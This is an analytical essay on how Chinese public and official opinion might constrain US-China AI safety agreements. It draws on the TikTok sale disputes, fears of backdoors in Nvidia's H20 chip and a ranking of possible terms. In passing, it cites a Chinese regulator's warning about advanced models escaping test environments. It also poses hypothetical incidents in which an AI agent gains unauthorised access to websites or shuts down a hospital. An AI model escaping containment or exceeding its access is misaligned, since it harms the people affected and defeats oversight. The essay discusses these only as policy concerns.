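Chinese company executives have less influence on public debate about AI policy than American executives do, according to Sheehan, though some have supported safety measures. Zhang Peng, the head of the start-up Zhipu (now Z.ai), joined Yao and other scientists in March 2024 in recommending red lines that AI development should not cross. At a summit in Seoul that May, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign a set of voluntary safety pledges.

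Experts can influence a rule but cannot stop leaders from rejecting it. Officials choose whom to consult, and Chinese policy advisers still repeat the party's saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. A scientist may be able to improve the definition of an AI incident but is much less likely to persuade the party to accept a halt while China is behind. Engineers have a different kind of power, because a reporting system depends on what they choose to tell their managers and the government. If they thought the system was mainly meant to help their American competitors, they could report as little as possible.

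## What past technology disputes with Washington show about backlash

Disputes over TikTok, Nvidia's H20 chip and AI safety partly test whether Chinese public opinion limits Beijing. In the TikTok dispute, which is the best documented, Chinese users attacked the founder of the app's parent company in 2020 for considering a sale. But in 2025 Beijing approved a deal that gave Americans control of the app in the United States, with little visible protest. The H20 dispute mainly shows the government's own objections. In the AI safety dispute, Beijing condemned an American slowdown proposal in September 2026 and agreed to an AI dialogue less than two weeks later.

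### The anger at ByteDance in 2020

On 31 July 2020 Trump said he planned to ban TikTok, a video app owned by the Beijing company ByteDance. The following Monday ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told employees that he was exploring options, including a sale of TikTok's American business. According to The China Project's *Chinese social media users call ByteDance founder unpatriotic and weak* (2020), Weibo users called him a "spineless traitor" and compared him unfavourably with Huawei, which had held out against American pressure. They searched his old posts for signs of disloyalty, and he deleted all the posts. Hundreds of people left one-star reviews for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in one phone maker's app store.

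Zhang said in a letter to his Chinese staff on 4 August that he understood the criticism, and that people with grievances against the US government tended to "lash out at us" (Yang and Goh, 2020, *ByteDance founder defends TikTok's U.S. strategy in staff letter*). Some users said they would uninstall Douyin. Others wanted ByteDance to leave the American market, as Google had left China in 2010 after refusing to censor its search results.

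These threats did little lasting damage to ByteDance. By September 2025, its chatbot, Doubao, was the most popular AI app in China (Thorbecke, 2025, *What A 'Win-Win' TikTok Deal Means To China*).

Opinion was also more varied than the insults suggest. TechNode (2020) translated some of the most popular posts. One WeChat article compared TikTok to a hill that Chinese soldiers had defended with heavy losses in the Korean War, and warned that losing TikTok would lead to one retreat after another. It had over 100,000 reads and 36,000 reactions. A blogger's post advising against playing "the nationalist card" had 57,000 reads but only 1,700 reactions.

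A larger share of readers seems to have reacted to the nationalist article than to the moderate one, but the gap may be small, because WeChat doesn't show exact read counts above 100,000. If a million people read the nationalist article, 3.6% of them reacted, compared with 3% for the moderate one.

The Chinese government was also angry about the forced sale of TikTok. The Foreign Ministry called it "bullying", and the state newspaper China Daily likened it to theft, according to The China Project's *Anger rises in China over Trump’s ‘inconceivable’ treatment of TikTok*. Beijing then restricted exports of AI technology, which made ByteDance limit the technology it would share with Oracle and Walmart, its likely American partners.

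Trump endorsed that deal on 19 September. Global Voices' *What Weibo and Chinese media are saying about TikTok's pending sale* (2020) quotes a popular economics blogger who called it the best way to deal with American pressure, because ByteDance would keep control of TikTok and its core algorithm. But a Chinese-language Global Times editorial compared it to the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers had imposed on the Qing dynasty. The newspaper objected that Oracle could inspect TikTok's source code, which was probably related to Douyin's. Many Weibo users supported the editorial.

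Policy therefore moved in the direction angry users wanted, but this does not show that they caused the change. Beijing had its own reasons to keep a valuable algorithm out of American hands, and state media were making the same complaints. The angriest users also demanded that ByteDance abandon the American market, and the export rules did not go nearly that far.

### The deal Beijing approved in 2025

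Chinese and American negotiators reached a framework agreement on TikTok in Madrid in September 2025, just after Washington added 23 Chinese semiconductor companies to a trade blacklist. China's trade representative, Li Chenggang, said Beijing would never seek an agreement at the expense of its principles or its companies (Xing and Wang, 2025, *China, US reach basic consensus on TikTok*). The Chinese government kept the right to approve any export or licensing of TikTok's technology. Two days later, the People's Daily attributed the agreement to "mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation" (quoted in Reuters, 2025, *China says US TikTok deal a 'win-win'*).

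The TikTok deal closed in January 2026. *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (Gordon, 2026) describes the final terms, which can be compared with the 2020 proposal.

| | Proposal of September 2020 | Deal closed in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Business covered | TikTok everywhere outside China | TikTok in the United States |
| ByteDance's stake | 80% by its own account, none by Oracle's | Just under 20% |
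| Algorithm | ByteDance keeps it | ByteDance keeps it, and the new venture retrains it on American data |
| Access to code | Oracle can inspect the source code | The new venture reviews the code |
| State media | "Unequal treaty" | "Win-win" |

Beijing conceded majority ownership of the American TikTok venture and control over its data and content moderation, but refused to let ByteDance sell the algorithm. ByteDance also kept TikTok's American advertising and online shopping business, and may receive a licensing fee of up to half of the venture's US profits.

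Users seem to have reacted far less than in 2020. When Trump approved the TikTok deal on 25 September 2025, Chinese state media were silent and discussion on social media was limited, according to Newsio's *China stays conspicuously quiet after Trump’s TikTok deal declaration* (2025), a republished CNBC report. A state-affiliated Weibo account quoted a Fudan University professor who called the deal a "win-win". But Asia Times quotes a columnist in Henan responding to people who thought China had come off worse. He argued that the algorithm was TikTok's real strength and remained under Beijing's control.

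The Fudan scholar Shen Yi took part in both debates. In 2020 he said it would be "selfish" of Zhang to sell TikTok's American operations, because a sale would encourage Washington to attack other Chinese companies. In 2025 he published details of the deal, which he attributed to "authoritative" sources. He stressed that ByteDance would own the algorithm and remain the largest single shareholder, but left out that Americans would hold six of the seven board seats. Pekingnology's *More details emerge on the TikTok deal in China* notes that Shen has long-standing ties to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and that the White House was just as selective in presenting the deal to Americans.

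### Why the second deal caused less anger

Better terms can explain only part of the difference. The later deal covered one country instead of most of the world, but it cut ByteDance's stake to less than a fifth. It also kept the right to inspect TikTok's code, which had been one of the newspaper's main complaints in 2020.

The government's position probably mattered more. In 2020 users could sound patriotic while attacking Zhang because he had begun sale talks before Beijing decided what it would allow. Anyone who called the 2025 deal a surrender would have been accusing the Chinese government. Censors may also have removed criticism, but the available reports don't show whether they did.

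Chinese internet users may also have stopped caring about TikTok, which doesn't operate in China. By 2025, ByteDance was better known there for AI. Thorbecke argues that the app had become something Xi could trade for more urgent things, such as tariff relief. A Fujian columnist quoted by Asia Times similarly praised negotiators for combining TikTok with tariffs, so that each side had to weigh its overall gains.

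If Beijing's approval kept people quiet, it could probably do the same for a deal affecting DeepSeek. If they were simply tired of TikTok, a concession involving DeepSeek could provoke the kind of anger seen in 2020. The two deals don't show which explanation is right, and a single report of limited discussion is weak evidence of how angry people were.

In either case, the head of a Chinese AI company would take a greater risk than a negotiator by accepting American limits before Beijing approved them; Zhang became a target within days of opening talks.

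### Nvidia's H20 and the fear of hidden controls

The H20 is a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. In 2025, the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell it to China in return for China resuming rare earth shipments. China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors", hidden features that would let an outsider access or control the chip, and state-linked commentators criticised the H20 as unsafe. Asia Times reports that Beijing warned that Nvidia's products could be tracked or even shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

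Beijing was discouraging the use of chips that Washington had agreed to sell and Chinese companies wanted. ByteDance alone was considering spending 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) on Nvidia processors in 2026, up from 85 billion in 2025, according to a newspaper report that Gordon cites. The government may have believed the warning, or wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, or both. The case is good evidence of official distrust of American chips but not of public opinion.

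Disputes over chips matter for AI safety because some proposals would use the chips themselves to check whether countries keep an agreement. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If each chip could do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 10,000 chips working together would reach the limit in about 290 days, and 100,000 would reach it in 29. An inspector would therefore need to know how many chips had worked together and for how long. Chips could record this automatically, and could also report their location to deter anyone from moving them to a secret data centre.

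These functions closely resemble what Beijing has warned about. Chinese officials would have to trust that an American-made chip reported only what the agreement required, and that nobody in Washington could use the same feature to switch it off. American officials may also want location checks because they are investigating alleged smuggling of Nvidia's best chips to China, which would make the feature harder to present as neutral.

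A less threatening design would record a chip's use without sending any data abroad or allowing remote shutdown. Inspectors from both countries could read the records on site. Chinese engineers would need to examine the design, and the same rules would have to cover chips in American data centres. This might overcome the fear of sabotage, but foreigners would still see how China uses its computing power.

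### Denunciation and agreement in September 2026

The Global Times attacked Dario Amodei's slowdown proposal as containment on 13 September 2026, and by 26 September Beijing had announced the AI dialogue and incident channel. This wasn't a reversal, because Beijing hadn't rejected talks. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the Foreign Ministry had responded to the way Amodei described China, without taking a position on any method of slowing AI. The regulator had warned on 1 September about advanced models escaping their test environments, so Beijing had its own reasons to discuss the problem before Amodei's essay appeared.

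Beijing gave up little. It agreed to exchange views and set up a channel with no written rules, but refused to accept the chip controls or a slowdown. State media, which had stayed silent when Trump approved the TikTok deal, announced this result. Xinhua issued it as an urgent bulletin (*Urgent*, 2026).

It is unclear how Chinese users reacted. Even if they did not object, that would be weak evidence about whether public opinion can block a deal, because no Chinese company lost anything under the agreement. The case does show that negotiators could still accept a milder American proposal two weeks after hostile coverage of an earlier one.

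The Shenzhen summit in November took place three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. Xi still gave Trump a rare airport welcome and a hug, and the Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and saw Trump as Xi's best option.

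Xi's public show of warmth toward Trump at the Shenzhen summit that week suggests he wasn't very worried about looking weak. Beijing had also negotiated over TikTok in Madrid just after new American restrictions. In both cases, it seems to have decided that a working relationship with Trump was worth the risk of criticism at home. But Xi made no known concession on AI in Shenzhen, so the summit doesn't show what would happen if he did.

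### Which terms would meet the most resistance

The terms below are ranked from least to most likely to provoke public resistance. The ranking is inferred from these cases and from the polls. Pollsters have asked Chinese respondents about a pause but, as far as is known, not about the other four terms. The government's objections are in a separate column because Beijing could reject a term that the public would accept.

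| Possible term | Likely public resistance | Government's own objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Very low | Low: agreed in principle, but reports could reveal secrets |
| Exchange of testing practices | Very low | Fairly low, if companies keep sensitive results |
| Outside evaluators in Chinese laboratories | Low if Chinese, high if American | Moderate if Chinese, very high if American |
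| Chip-based verification | Moderate, and higher if state media warn of backdoors | Very high for American-controlled features |
| Agreed slowdown | High, but lower if both countries clearly slow down | Very high while China is behind |

An incident channel comes first because Beijing has already announced one and because both countries would have to report incidents. The main difficulty is how it would work. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two countries would then have to agree on when to tell each other. He expected one trigger to be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country.

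Public anger could make a crisis channel between the two governments harder to use than to create. In 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the United States said was an accident. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital, and the public heard about it before the two governments had spoken, Chinese leaders might find it hard to publicly accept that the shutdown was an accident. This is speculation, but it is a reason to write procedures for the channel before an incident.

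An exchange of testing practices would be almost as easy. Bessent expects one, and Chinese technical guidance already recommends that developers check safety during training. Few people would notice engineers comparing tests. The government would probably worry most that detailed results could reveal what Chinese models can do in a cyberattack, or how to get round their safeguards.

Resistance to outside evaluators would depend heavily on who they were. Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms, but Zhao says current rules give independent evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory. Beijing could give that role to Chinese experts without offending national pride, though companies might object to delays and the risk of leaks.

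American evaluators would be much harder to accept. The TikTok deal is a limited precedent. Beijing let a mostly American-owned company review a Chinese app's code, but that company reviews a service for Americans. Giving an American an employee's access to DeepSeek's offices in China would be closer to the foreign privileges that the phrase "unequal treaty" calls to mind, and could meet more public resistance than chip-based verification.

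Chip-based verification is more likely to provoke a backlash than Chinese evaluators because the government has already told people that American chips may be unsafe. State media could turn a technical subject into a national one just by repeating that warning. If Beijing instead endorsed a jointly designed system, most people would probably pay little attention, so the real obstacle is official distrust.

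A slowdown would probably meet the most resistance, because it would visibly hold back famous companies in a country where many people fear falling behind. About a third of the students in the 2024 survey supported a worldwide pause, which suggests that resistance to one would not be overwhelming, but a halt by China alone would be much harder to defend.

The government's objection is clearer than the public's. The Straits Times reports that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it catching up, and that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that any kind of AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Some companies would object too. Zhao notes that Zhipu and MiniMax are publicly listed, and that companies that depend on investors often need to show growth. But he adds that a company short of money for computing may postpone training anyway.

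The design of a slowdown could reduce these objections. A pause that began everywhere on the same date would preserve the American lead. Under another design, each company would stop only when its own model showed a specified dangerous ability. If American models reached that point in January and Chinese models in July, American companies would stop six months earlier. Beijing could then tell the public that American companies had to stop first. It might still refuse if American companies could resume before Chinese companies reached the same point, because the rule would then stop Chinese companies just as they were catching up.
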